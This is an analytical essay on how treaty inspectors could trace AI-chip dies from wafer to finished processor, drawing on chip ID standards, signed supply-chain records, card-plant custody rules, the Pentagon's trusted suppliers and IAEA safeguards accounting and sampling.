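An inspector needs electrical access to read the number inside a die. IEEE (2013), the engineering standards body, included a chip ID register in 1149.1-2013, its standard for a chip's test port. An instruction called ECIDCODE reads the number, according to Keysight's *New IEEE Standards for Board and System Tests*. The working group's chair said at the time that suitable tools cost less than $250, IEEE-USA InSight reported. He hoped most digital chips would carry such IDs within about five years of the standard gaining a foothold.

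The standard has been inactive since March 2024, under IEEE's procedure for standards that go ten years without revision. IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Port and Boundary-Scan Architecture* still lists a revision authorised in June 2022 as an active project. Chipmakers can still use the 2013 version, but a treaty should specify its own requirements for reading IDs rather than simply refer to the standard.

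### Signing each handoff

Wafer marks, lot records, wafer maps and chip IDs are routine for large digital chips in 2026. More packagers are keeping die-by-die records, but the practice is still uneven. The industry has no common way to prove that one company's record follows from the previous company's. The leading proposal is to link the records with digital certificates.

A certificate is a small file with a digital signature. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. Tom Katsioulas of the consultancy Archon Design Solutions described a sequence of certificates for chips in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*. The fab signs a certificate giving the lot, the wafer, the manufacturing process and the sort results. The OSAT signs another for the package, which contains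 its assembly and test data and a hash of each wafer certificate. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The makers of the circuit board and the complete system add their own certificates, so a buyer can check the chain back to the wafer.

If a fab rewrote its sort results to hide some good dies, the new file would not match the hash that the OSAT had signed. To hide the change, the fab and the OSAT would have to falsify their records together, along with anyone later in the chain who had relied on them. But a certificate cannot show that the first entry was true, and a fab could leave a wafer out of the records entirely by not issuing a certificate for it.

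Katsioulas expects the chip designer to control the system. The designer would specify the certificate's contents through the foundry's secure portal, and the foundry would issue the certificate under the designer's authority. This arrangement suits a company trying to keep counterfeits out of its market, but an inspector would need separate access because the designer has a stake in how many chips the parties count.

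Some of this exists inside single companies. NVIDIA's documentation describes a hierarchy for a security chip in its server switches, with a root authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters and a provisioning authority at each manufacturing facility. Each device holds private keys that never leave it, and NVIDIA supplies certificates that vouch for those keys, so reading a genuine device's public number is not enough to imitate it.

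Systems for linking chip records between companies have mostly been specified but not yet put into use. SEMI published a blockchain standard, T25, in April 2024 and a broader one, T26, in September 2025. T26 defines a shared ledger covering every stage from wafer supply to distribution, and lists compliance with export rules as one of its uses (SEMI, 2025). Semiconductor Engineering reports that Huntley has seen estimates of at least $100,000 for each factory's node, and more for a large plant. That is very little compared with the cost of an advanced packaging line. Yet SEMI's chief technology officer said in the same article that the industry had yet to develop a global system for tracking chips through their lives, and disagreed about whether it was worth the risk. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), a summary of a talk by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna, still presents signed records and independent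 audits as a framework for companies to adopt.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. When NIST, the US standards agency, drafted a traceability framework with chips as its main example, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked it to store only links to companies' data and to limit who could search them. The association feared that someone could use bulk searches to map a company's sales volume, suppliers and customers, which is close to what a treaty inspector would need to do. It also wanted NIST to delete the proposed record types "Process / Convert", "Split" and "Modify", and leave those events, which include sawing a wafer into dies, to each manufacturer. The association's preferred design could still serve a treaty, but only if inspectors had the right to follow any link and see the records behind it.

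### How an identity fails

A die can leave the fab without any ID. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for an open-source security block used in data-centre chips, assumes that every fuse starts at zero and that a tester writes the identity. Engineers may see no reason to write an ID to a die that has failed testing, but failed parts sometimes reach customers. A manager at the test-equipment maker Teradyne told Semiconductor Engineering that customers of a previous employer had returned devices that failed testing but were somehow shipped anyway. An inspector who finds only zeros in the ID fuses knows that something is wrong, but not which fab or wafer the die came from. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring testers to write the ID before they know whether the die works, and to list any die too damaged to accept one.

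Copied IDs are harder to notice. The tester that writes a true number into a blank die can just as easily write one already used on a declared die. Each chip looks genuine on its own, so the fraud shows only when someone reads both. If inspectors read a random 10 per cent of all chips, they have a 1 per cent chance of reading both chips in any given pair (0.1 × 0.1). With 500 copied IDs, the chance of finding at least one pair rises to about 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). This assumes that inspectors can reach both chips. If the copies are in a secret data centre, inspectors will not find duplicates by sampling elsewhere.

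Some IDs are readable only with the designer's help. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* says that a program can read the 512-bit ID on the company's automotive chips only through NVIDIA's software and with a setting switched on. The names of the software's functions suggest that it returns a hash, in which case an inspector could not work out the lot or wafer without a list from NVIDIA. For the H100 data-centre processor, a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *GPU authenticity* recommends a special security mode, a compatible Intel or AMD processor and NVIDIA's checking software. If NVIDIA stopped cooperating, inspectors would have only the mark on the package and a number they could not interpret. They should therefore obtain the decoding method, or the full list of IDs, before they need it.

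When a package combines dies from several makers, tracing them depends heavily on the packager. A package might contain ten dies with ten IDs, some of them physically unreadable because they are buried in a stack, as the Teradyne manager pointed out to Semiconductor Engineering. The package carries one mark for all ten, and only the assembly record shows what is inside. For parts without individual IDs, that record may give only a batch number, so someone could swap two parts from the same batch without leaving a trace. A swapped compute die would show up at final test if the tester read its fuses, so inspectors should ask for those readings as well as the assembly record.

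A record may also be complete but inaccessible to inspectors. Leading chip designers have built their own traceability systems, mostly to improve yield and quality, and many of these systems cannot exchange data with the rest of the supply chain. An inspector could then read an ID but not retrieve its history. An outsider could not tell a company protecting a trade secret from one hiding a diversion, so the treaty has to treat an unexplained refusal to share records as a breach.

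### Fuses and fingerprints

Fuses are hard to rewrite once a tester has set them. Blowing a fuse changes a 0 to a 1, and changing it back would require rebuilding the circuit. Someone who tampered with wafer number 14 (001110 in binary) could turn it into 15 (001111) but not into 13 (001101). In the blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya argues that choosing an arbitrary new number would mean opening the package and altering the die with a focused ion beam. This protects dies that already have honest IDs, but it doesn't stop someone from writing a false number into a blank die.

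A physical unclonable function, or PUF, deals with that weakness by deriving the identity from the silicon. One common type uses SRAM, the fast memory built into most processors. Each cell contains two nearly identical halves, and microscopic differences between them tip the cell towards 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Thousands of cells produce a pattern that differs from die to die. A few cells give different values from one start to the next, so the chip uses error correction to recover the same key from the pattern every time. A checker can then send the chip a random challenge and verify its signed answer without learning the key.

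Even the fab could not deliberately make a second die with the same pattern. A Synopsys manager told Semiconductor Engineering that the company's PUF had worked on every standard manufacturing process it had tried since the 350-nanometre generation of the 1990s. PUFs take up area, use power and lengthen testing, which is a burden for very small chips but should matter little for a processor the size of Blackwell.

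A PUF also has a serious drawback for treaty purposes: its pattern is random, so it doesn't encode the die's lot, wafer or position. Someone has to read the pattern at wafer sort and record where the die came from. If nobody enrolled a die, an inspector can still read its fingerprint and learn that it is missing from the database, but not who made it. AI dies should have both a fuse ID to give the origin and a PUF key to show that nobody has copied the ID. Even then, an unregistered die would run unless its designer added a lock that required an activation key.

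### What TSMC probably has on file

If TSMC already keeps the ID of every AI die it has made, inspectors could start with a list of most of the world's AI chips. nacicankaya argues that it does, writing "most definitely" in the post's title but "in all likelihood" in the text. nacicankaya reasons from general practice: chip IDs have been standard for over a decade, and a foundry needs them to trace faults and improve yields.

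TSMC's own documents support part of this. When TSMC opened Advanced Backend Fab 6, a packaging and test plant in Taiwan, it announced that the plant builds a complete production history for each die (TSMC, 2023). TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says that customers can use its online portal to see logistics information on fabrication, advanced packaging, testing and transport. A year later, *Business Activities*, a chapter of TSMC's 2025 annual report, described the company as still extending its manufacturing system to its packaging plants to create a chain of process management "from wafer to die". These statements show that TSMC tracks individual dies in at least one large plant and is working towards doing so across the company.

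They do not show that TSMC has a single list of all AI dies, that the histories include chip IDs and rejects, or how long TSMC keeps them. nacicankaya also assumes that the tester writes the ID while the die is still at the fab. But some wafers go to outside test houses for sorting, and KYEC's *My Fab* lists the company's capacity as about 350,000 wafers a month. KYEC may write the IDs for any wafers it sorts and send copies to NVIDIA or TSMC. The records very likely exist for most recent AI dies, since all three companies need them. It is much less certain that TSMC alone could produce a full list.

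nacicankaya wants TSMC to protect its records now, before anyone has a strong reason to change them. The worry is insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets, and someone with similar access might be able to erase the records of smuggled chips. Under the proposal, TSMC would compute a hash of each chip's record, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. TSMC would publish only the final hash, which would change if anyone altered a single record. To prove later that a particular chip was on a list of a million, it would need to disclose that chip's record and about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Its 534 customers could keep their order volumes private.

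Publishing a hash of the wafer list would cost almost nothing and would be worth doing even without a treaty. The hash protects the list from later changes, but it cannot reveal a wafer that TSMC left out at the start. nacicankaya considers that threat somewhat contrived, because it would mean making secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is a fair answer for chips made before an agreement. Once an agreement limits production, though, a fab has a motive to omit wafers from the first day, and the hash would not reveal the omission.

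## Guarding wafers, dies and scrap in storage and transit

An ID lets an inspector recognise a die, but it does not prevent theft. The 1,050 good dies from a full carrier weigh about 1.6 kilograms before thinning, and the bare silicon would fill less than a litre. A thief could carry them all in a backpack, and they would be enough for 525 processors. Somebody therefore has to guard the goods between counts, in a way that leaves evidence an outsider can check.

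Part of the chip industry already guards wafers, dies and scrap this way. A chip for a bank card is cheap, but criminals can use a stolen one to make a forgery, so card companies and governments publish detailed security rules for the plants that handle them. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) comes from six European certification bodies working with card makers and test laboratories. It applies to sites that design, make, test or package chips for certification under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The rules still have "trial use" status, but the EU's certification scheme adopted an earlier version in October 2023, according to ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023). Outsourced test firms also take part, including Sigurd Microelectronics, whose *Site Security Target Lite for Sigurd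 Hukou* (2017) is the public version of its security document for that plant.

The other set of rules, for plants that make cards and embed chips in them, comes from the card companies' standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council. Its *Card Production and Provisioning Physical Security Requirements* (2016) has since been revised, but the 2016 version shows how closely a plant can track a cheap product.

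### Carriers, trucks and the count on arrival

Wafers leave a fab in closed plastic carriers that nobody should open outside a cleanroom, because dust ruins dies. An inspector at a loading bay therefore can't open a carrier to count the wafers, but can weigh it. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 128 grams, so an ordinary scale will reveal a missing one unless someone has put a blank wafer in its place. The packager will discover the swap when it reads the marks on the wafers, so the sender and receiver should both report the marks as well as the number of wafers.

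For road transport, the Joint Interpretation Library gives the example of sealed boxes in a locked vehicle that drives directly to its destination with no other cargo. Two people stay with the vehicle throughout, and a GPS unit reports its position. The seal numbers should be unpredictable, because a thief who could guess them could prepare matching seals in advance. The sender tells the recipient how many boxes and pieces to expect, the seal numbers, the route, the driver's name and the licence plate. If inspectors received the same message when the truck left, neither the sender nor the recipient could later change the figures unnoticed.

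The PCI Security Standards Council requires an inspection of locks and seals, and a written receipt completed by two people, whenever custody passes from one firm or carrier to another. If a container is missing, is late or shows signs of tampering, the shipment may not move again until the card plant has told both the card company and the bank that ordered the cards. The plant must report any loss or theft to them and to the police within 24 hours.

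Its rules for air freight would fit the wafers that TSMC flies from Arizona to Taiwan. They require locked or sealed containers, a nonstop route where possible and secure storage on the ground. They forbid carrying goods by hand or consolidating them with other cargo. Inspectors should focus most on the hours at each airport, because a box is easier to reach in a cargo shed than in flight. A tracker on the truck will not help there, and on the road it shows only the truck's route, not whether the box stayed inside.

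The receiver counts the goods on arrival, before accepting responsibility for them. Card plants must include rejects and samples in that count. They repeat the count at the end of every production step, with two people counting at the same time and signing the result. Anyone who corrects a figure must cross it out with a single line, so that it stays legible, and initial the change. An advanced packaging plant would do most of this by machine, but its software should also keep old entries.

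### Die banks

A die bank is a tempting target because a theft could go unnoticed for months, but it is easy to guard because people have few legitimate reasons to enter.

Card plants keep a log of everything that enters or leaves the vault, with a running balance. Each month two employees count the stock without knowing the result of the previous count, so they can't copy it. The Joint Interpretation Library also requires the building to have one layer of protection that detects an intruder and another that delays the intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive.

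Treaty inspectors could count the contents of each cabinet or box, seal it, and then check only the seals on most visits. They would still open a few boxes at random, because a plant could have filled one with dummy dies before the inspectors sealed it.

### Destroying rejects in front of a witness

Witnessed destruction removes most of the gain from overstating the reject rate, because good dies reported as rejects are shredded with the real rejects. Anyone trying to profit from the false figure would also have to get the good dies past the witness.

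Card-chip makers protect rejects and scrap as assets, and they must be able to trace every piece they destroy. The Joint Interpretation Library describes a rolling mill that cuts each edge of every die three times while a camera records the work. In a card plant, two employees count and shred the material together in a separate room. They must not stop once they have started, and before leaving they check that nothing is stuck in the machine. They must destroy the chip as well as the plastic around it.

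Three cuts per edge would reduce a card chip two millimetres across to half-millimetre fragments, but would leave pieces of about 6.5 by 8 millimetres from an AI die of 26 by 33 millimetres. Pieces that size would almost certainly not compute, but a treaty should set a maximum fragment size so that the rule does not weaken as dies get bigger.

Rejected dies are easiest to count while they are still on the film, because they are in their original positions and software can compare a photograph of the film with the wafer map. A gap where the map records a reject means someone has taken a rejected die. A fab shipping 20,000 wafers a month, with 18 rejects on each, would produce 360,000 rejects a month. That is too many to count by hand, but the software would only have to check 20,000 photographs. A photograph can't show that a die is genuine, so inspectors should also examine a few of the dies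 under a microscope.

Engineers need to keep some failed dies and packages to find out what went wrong. Unless the plant signs these parts out to named people and later collects them for destruction, its failure-analysis laboratory becomes the easiest place to divert parts that should be shredded. The plant should shred failed packages whole, since the compute dies or memory inside may still work.

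| Point of custody | What an inspector would examine | What a breach might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed carrier | Seal number, weight, wafer marks on opening | A seal that differs from the sender's notice, a light box, an unknown wafer mark |
| Truck and aircraft | Tracker log, receipts, hours in airport storage | An unplanned stop, a late arrival, a missing signature |
| Count on receipt | Both firms' signed counts and any corrections | An overwritten figure, a shortage reported days late |
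| Die bank | Seals, door log, running balance, a few opened boxes | A door opening with no matching stock entry, a short box |
| Shredder | Photographs of the film, video, destruction record, fragments | A gap where the map shows a reject, a break in the video, too little scrap |

### The Pentagon's trusted suppliers

The US Defense Department has the closest precedent for covering the route from wafer to tested chip. It wants to stop anyone from tampering with the custom chips in its weapons or learning their secrets. In 2003 it called for a strategy on trusted suppliers, and its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) now accredits them. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* covers design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and test, as well as the brokers who handle chips in between. In September 2023 the programme had 83 accredited suppliers offering 193 accredited services, according to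 Chesebrough (2023), a contractor who does outreach for it.

According to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), a company seeking accreditation needs security-cleared sites and staff, a chain-of-custody plan with procedures and records, and internal and external audits. In its public description, DMEA promises an assured chain of custody but gives no rules for counting, transport or scrap. The card standards are much more useful to a treaty drafter on those points. IPC (2020), an electronics standards body, has a related standard for circuit board makers that covers traceability, serial numbers and the destruction of scrap.

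An accredited plant does not necessarily guard everything it makes. The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) advised buyers to ask for the trusted process in their contracts, because an accredited supplier might not otherwise use it. A treaty would have to make custody the default for every advanced wafer, because a buyer hoping to hide chips would not ask for it.

A more serious criticism comes from a panel of 27 experts that reviewed the Pentagon's approach for Congress under Victoria Coleman, then the US Air Force's chief scientist. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) described the trusted foundry model as "based on trusting humans". The model mainly protects secrets, and the panel called it "reasonable to assume (but impossible to prove)" that cleared staff have not subverted production.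 The panel also thought that controls built around people would add cost and little value in highly automated leading-edge fabs. At the time, DMEA had no plan to accredit any manufacturing process more advanced than 12 nanometres, several generations behind the one used for AI dies.

The panel wanted to combine trusted staff with checks on the data that a fab's machines already produce. An unexpected delay in a lot's progress, for example, might show when someone had a chance to tamper with it, and process data could reveal that a fab had made more chips than the customer ordered. In a pilot, two foundries provided the data requested, though the panel called the sharing of proprietary data a major barrier. The pilot covered only the fab, but the panel rated packaging among the stages most open to tampering and wafer fabrication among the least. That ranking concerns sabotage and leaks, not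 missing dies, but it suggests that the Pentagon has concentrated its protection on the wrong part of the chain. A June 2025 Department of Defense instruction keeps accredited suppliers "where appropriate" and also calls for assurance based on evidence.

### What nuclear inspectors leave to seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors, unlike the card industry and the Pentagon, assume that the owner of the plant might be the one cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can't keep an inspector in every storage area, so its inspectors measure the material and seal it or point cameras at it before they leave.

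Specialists call this containment and surveillance. According to a training course in Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), measurement and bookkeeping show that the material is present, and the seals and cameras show that nothing has changed since. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement, which saves a good deal of work. Measurements with radiation instruments have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and greater precision requires a laboratory.

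The IAEA's ordinary metal seal can be used only once. Inspectors remove it and send it back, and specialists check that it is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. The IAEA uses about 20,000 a year, according to its *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021, partly by having people feel and study each one, and that it has been looking for a replacement that inspectors can verify on site.

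Inspectors can check the COBRA seal on site. It is a loop of fibre-optic cable whose ends show a unique pattern of light. Inspectors photograph the pattern after fitting the seal and compare it with a new photograph at each visit. About 1,000 are in use. Chip inspectors would need a seal of this kind for carriers, because a packager will want to open each carrier soon after it arrives. A laboratory could expose a false seal weeks later, but the dies might be in another country by then.

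Cameras are harder to transfer from nuclear safeguards to chips. In 2016 the IAEA had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 installed seals. An early IAEA article noted that film of a reactor being refuelled shows when the machine or the transport cask moved, but not exactly how many fuel elements went into the cask. The agency makes up for this with other checks. The problem is worse with dies, because moving spent fuel takes a crane and shielding, whereas a die fits in a closed hand and emits nothing that a detector at the door could pick up.

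Cameras work best where people should be moving only whole boxes or nothing at all, such as loading bays, die bank doors and shredder rooms. Seals suit carriers in transit, stored dies and bins of rejects. Neither helps much on an assembly floor, where machines handle loose dies all day, so inspectors there have to rely on counts of what goes in and comes out.

If the seal on a box of dies breaks by accident, inspectors can recount the dies exactly. This is one advantage chips have over nuclear material, which inspectors would have to remeasure with an instrument that may be off by several per cent.

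### Volume, cost and who wants the custody

Trusted suppliers handle small quantities. In 2014 custom-made chips, the main reason for the programme, made up less than 2 per cent of the microcircuits that the Pentagon bought. The accredited companies pay for their own security. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that DMEA had spent $32.4 million over five and a half years maintaining its own foundry, which served five requests, at about $6.5 million each. That money was spent on keeping a fab ready rather than on guarding chips, but it shows that the programme's economics are very different from those of mass production.

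Card plants are a better guide to volume, since they apply their counts and seals to a mass product that sells for very little. The expense would be far smaller relative to the price of an AI processor. If each processor sells for $30,000 and a carrier of wafers yields 500, a $5,000 escorted journey for that carrier would cost about 0.03 per cent of the finished chips' value. The number of seals also looks manageable. A fab shipping 800 carriers a month, with one seal on each, would use 9,600 seals a year, about half of what the IAEA uses worldwide, although shipments between packagers and test houses would need more.

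Little public evidence shows how often these rules fail. The inspector general's audit concerned the use of a foundry, not missing chips. Each card company runs its own compliance programme, so no single body is responsible for reporting on all the plants. The standards set out what plants have to do, which is weaker evidence of security than a record of thefts caught and missed.

The payment card companies and the Pentagon also want their goods guarded. A bank that orders a million cards wants to know if ten go missing, and the plant is liable for unexplained losses and must insure against them. NVIDIA has similar reasons to care about its dies. As long as the customer is honest, these security practices are a good precedent for protecting against theft by employees, careless drivers and a packager that secretly sells dies.

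It is much weaker against a state that wants to evade an agreement and can give orders to the fab and the packager. The two employees who count together then answer to the same manager. The plant owns the cameras and can lose the recordings, which card plants have to keep for only 90 days. A duty to report losses within 24 hours is useless if the management arranged the loss. Card plants may make only as many cards as a signed order specifies, but that limit doesn't help if the buyer secretly signs a second order. The card plants' experience is still evidence that plants can seal, count and shred at high volume without halting production.

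Under a treaty, inspectors would have to take over the customer's role. They would issue the seals, choose the dates of the blind counts and receive the camera recordings directly. One of the two people at the shredder would have to work for them. This would not require a permanent post at every plant. If inspectors sealed the reject bins and the plant shredded the contents once a week, one inspector could witness the destruction of a month's 360,000 rejects in four or five visits.

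## Reconciling what the fab ships with what packagers and testers receive

Guarding goods between counts is useful only if someone compares the counts. Reconciliation means matching one site's record of what it sent with the next site's record of what it received, used, scrapped and still holds. A fab that ships 20,000 wafers a month sends out about 800 carriers with more than a million dies. The firms that handle them keep records in different units, weeks apart.

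Inspectors start by checking individual shipments. The packager's receipt for a carrier should show the same shipment number, lot, wafer marks and quantity as the fab's dispatch note. If the fab recorded 25 wafers and the packager counted 24, the shipper-receiver difference is one wafer.

Next, inspectors balance each site's books over a fixed period, such as a month:

opening stock + receipts = shipments + scrap + closing stock

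Suppose an assembly plant starts the month with 3,000 dies, receives 44,100 and has 5,000 left at the end. It must have shipped or scrapped 42,100. If it reports 40,800 dies shipped inside packages and 1,260 scrapped, then 40 dies are missing. Matching shipments against receipts would not reveal this, because the dies disappeared inside the plant.

Finally, inspectors balance the whole chain from the fab gate to the last test:

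dies on wafers leaving the fab = dies in finished chips + dies scrapped at all sites + increase in stocks and goods in transit

Transfers between sites cancel out in this sum. Every quantity in it has to be in dies, because a mistake in converting wafers or packages into dies shows up only when everyone uses the same unit.

Inspectors need all three checks because errors can cancel out. If a sender and a receiver both write 1,040 for a box of 1,050 dies, their shipment records match and the chain still balances. But the sender has ten fewer dies than its own books show, and the receiver has ten more. If the receiver's extra dies are gone by the time inspectors count, the sender's shortage is the only sign of them.

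### How nuclear inspectors treat transfers and losses

The IAEA has used the same arithmetic to track uranium and plutonium for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that these materials are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. Dies emit no radiation, but inspectors can count them exactly.

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as

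MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the stock that staff actually find at the end. This is the site balance rearranged, with scrap included in Y. In the assembly plant above, MUF is 40 dies.

A plant that handles powders and liquids normally has some MUF even when everyone is honest, because its instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The agency's standard figure for the expected uncertainty is 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, 4 per cent for separately stored scrap and 25 per cent for stored waste. A stricter rule applies to sites that hold only countable items, and it should apply to chips too. MUF at such sites should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be a bookkeeping mistake.

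The same difference affects how large a gap between the sender's and receiver's figures an inspector can ignore. eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material*, the US rules for plants with large amounts of weapon-usable material, require an investigation only when the gap is statistically unusual and also exceeds 50 grams or 0.5 per cent of the amount, whichever is larger. If a chip agreement copied the percentage, 220 dies, enough for 110 two-die processors, could disappear from a delivery of 44,100 without requiring an investigation. A chip agreement should instead require one for a gap of even a single die.

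Another US rule worth copying has plants add up their shipper-receiver differences over six months and look for a hidden bias if the total is too large. Honest miscounts go in both directions and tend to cancel, while theft produces only losses. A packager that comes up two dies short every week may have an excuse each time, but the running total would reveal the steady loss.

The IAEA also has long experience of checking one party's report of sending a shipment against another's report of receiving it, which it calls transit matching. According to a paper from FDD (2017), an American think tank, this is among the tasks the agency completes before it can be highly confident that nobody has diverted a significant quantity (roughly enough for one bomb) from a facility.

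Most of the matching is automatic. Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016) reported in *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* that the agency received about 900,000 transaction reports a year, about 500,000 of them on transfers. Its software could match about 95 per cent of transfers within a country but only 25 per cent of those between countries. Staff had to handle the rest and regularly send governments lists of unmatched transfers. The guidance warned governments against leaving cases open for months, years or even decades.

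Mismatches between shippers' and receivers' records mostly have mundane causes. The U.S. Department of Energy (2016) listed wrong batch names and weights, later corrections, and cancelled or redirected shipments. Gilligan and colleagues gave workshop participants the example of a ship that broke down and returned to port after its government had reported the export. They also explained that countries with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so one side may report a transfer that the other leaves out.

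For chips, the number of people the inspectorate needs would depend on which of those two match rates applied. If a fab shipped 9,600 carriers a year, staff would have to sort out 480 at the domestic rate and 7,200 at the international one. An agreement should therefore require every firm to use the sender's shipment number and lot name, even if its own software assigns new ones.

Gilligan and colleagues also advised receivers to report the sender's quantity first and submit their own measurement later as a correction. This makes matching easier, but a lazy or dishonest receiver could copy the sender's figure and never count. A chip receipt should record the announced and counted quantities separately, so that software can match the announced quantity and inspectors can check the count.

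### An illustrative run of 1,000 wafers

The following example uses invented yields and a compute die of 814 square millimetres, slightly smaller than the largest that a standard lithography machine can print. Using the approximation for whole dies on a 300-millimetre wafer, the number per wafer is

π × 300² / (4 × 814) − π × 300 / √(2 × 814) = 86.8 − 23.4 = 63.5,

or 63 whole dies. In practice an inspector would read the number off the wafer map. The layout is the same on every wafer of a given product, so the starting count is exact: 1,000 wafers have 63,000 dies.

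Seventy per cent of the dies pass wafer sort, leaving 44,100 good ones. The plant puts two in each package, so it starts 22,050 packages. Of these, 97 per cent survive assembly, and 95 per cent of those pass final test, leaving about 20,319 finished processors. The table is based on the assumption that every site starts and ends with no inventory.

| Stage | Dies in | Dies sent on | Dies kept as scrap |
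|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer sort and dicing | 63,000 | 44,100 | 18,900 |
| Assembly | 44,100 | 42,776, in 21,388 packages | 1,324, in 662 packages |
| Final test | 42,776 | 40,638, in 20,319 packages | 2,138, in 1,069 packages |
| Whole chain | 63,000 | 40,638 | 22,362 |

The records balance because the 40,638 dies in finished chips and the 22,362 scrapped dies add up to 63,000. An inspector who checks only finished chips has to rely on the firms' own count of the scrap, which is more than a third of the dies.

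### Checking against an average or against a list

If inspectors cannot see the records for each die but know how many wafers went in and what the yields usually are, they can estimate how many processors should have come out and compare that with the actual number. The estimate is only as accurate as the yield figures.

If the true assembly yield is 98 per cent but the packager reports 97, the packager can remove 1 per cent of the 22,050 packages made from 1,000 wafers, and the records will still balance. That is about 220 packages, containing about 441 dies. Over 100,000 wafers, which the fab would ship in five months, the same misreporting would cover the loss of 44,100 dies, enough for 22,050 processors. A one-point error at wafer sort would cover a larger loss, 630 dies per 1,000 wafers, because it applies to all 63,000 dies.

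More data would not solve this, mainly because a firm that has understated its yield from the start gives outsiders no period of honest reporting to compare against. Random variation matters less. If each package failed independently with a 3 per cent chance, luck alone would move the number of failures among the 22,050 packages from 1,000 wafers by about 25 either way (√(22,050 × 0.97 × 0.03)). Over 100,000 wafers the figure is about 250, while a one-point error in the yield hides 22,050 packages. Real yields vary more than this, because a badly adjusted machine can spoil an entire lot of wafers.

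Chip companies have often accepted a check based on yield. ChipPAC's *Assembly / Final Test Subcontract Agreement* is a contract from the early 2000s with Fairchild, an American maker of mostly inexpensive chips. Each quarter, the companies calculated assembly yield by comparing devices shipped with good dies received. If the yield fell far enough below the agreed minimum, Fairchild could charge the packager for the dies. The formula left out "die count variances", which suggests that the two companies' counts did not always agree. This arrangement helps a customer recover its money, but it does not show where the dies went, which an inspector needs to know.

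Inspectors with a list of every die can ask what happened to each one. Each die's ID, or its position on the wafer if it has no readable ID, must have one current status: inside a named package, in stock at a named site, in transit under a given shipment number, or scrapped. The plant keeps every reject until an inspector has checked it. A die without a status is a discrepancy whatever the yield, so inspectors no longer need to judge what the yield should have been. However, the list reveals the yield, which inspectors would have to keep secret.

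In the example, the packager that understated its assembly yield by one point would have to report 882 failed packages when only 662 had failed. If it has removed the 220 working packages, the reject store will be 220 short. If they are still there, inspectors will find working processors among the rejects after testing a few.

An operator can falsify a list, and the IAEA has names for the main ways of doing so. In "diversion into D", the operator removes material and falsifies the books to show that it is still there. D is the difference between what the operator declares and what the inspector measures, so only a measurement can expose the diversion. The agency also warns of "MUF tuners", which are entries for discards, waste or corrections that an operator can use to make the books balance. At a chip plant, the most convenient entry of this kind would record good dies as failures.

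### How many rejects to retest

Inspectors can't retest every reject, but they don't have to. The IAEA calculates how many items to check with

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up to a whole number. Here N is the number of items in the pile, D is the number of false ones that inspectors want to be able to catch and β is the chance they will accept of missing them all. The glossary gives 20, 50 and 90 per cent as common targets for the chance of detection. The table uses 95 per cent, so β is 0.05, and the 18,900 dies reported as failures at wafer sort.

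| Good dies among the 18,900 reported failures | Dies to retest |
|---|---|
| 441 | 128 |
| 44 | 1,244 |
| 10 | 4,893 |
| 1 | 17,955 |

Inspectors can detect large-scale cheating with few retests, and packages need even fewer than dies. If 220 of 882 reported assembly failures are really good, retesting 12 is enough. The number of retests hardly grows with the size of the plant if the cheat takes a constant share. With 44,100 good dies among the 1.89 million sort rejects from 100,000 wafers, inspectors would need to retest 129 rejects, one more than for 1,000 wafers.

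A thief who takes only a few dies from a very large pile is much harder to catch. To detect the loss of 200 dies, enough for 100 processors, among those 1.89 million rejects, inspectors would have to retest 28,099. Before anyone can draw up a sampling plan, the parties have to agree on how many missing chips would matter, as nuclear inspectors did when they settled on a "significant quantity" of material.

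The formula assumes that inspectors draw dies at random from the whole pile. Retesting every reject on a few wafers is quicker, because loading a wafer takes longer than probing one more die, but it can easily miss tampering confined to a small share of the wafers. Suppose someone has relabelled ten good dies as rejects on each of 44 wafers, so that their apparent yield falls from 70 to 54 per cent, which is low but believable. Retesting all the rejects on seven random wafers also takes about 130 tests, but the chance of including any of the 44 is about 27 per cent.

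The figure of 128 tests also assumes that every good die passes the retest. If only 80 per cent pass, because handling has damaged some, inspectors need about 160 tests. They should include a few dies known to work, in case the plant has set the tester to fail everything.

A working die in the reject pile does not prove cheating. The test company SemiGen rechecks failed devices because a badly seated board, a worn socket or a misaligned handler can make a good device fail, according to its *Terms and Conditions of Sale*. If 0.5 per cent of honest rejects pass a second test, a sample of 128 rejects will contain at least one working die 47 per cent of the time. Inspectors who sampled monthly and treated each such die as a violation would wrongly accuse an honest plant nearly every other month.

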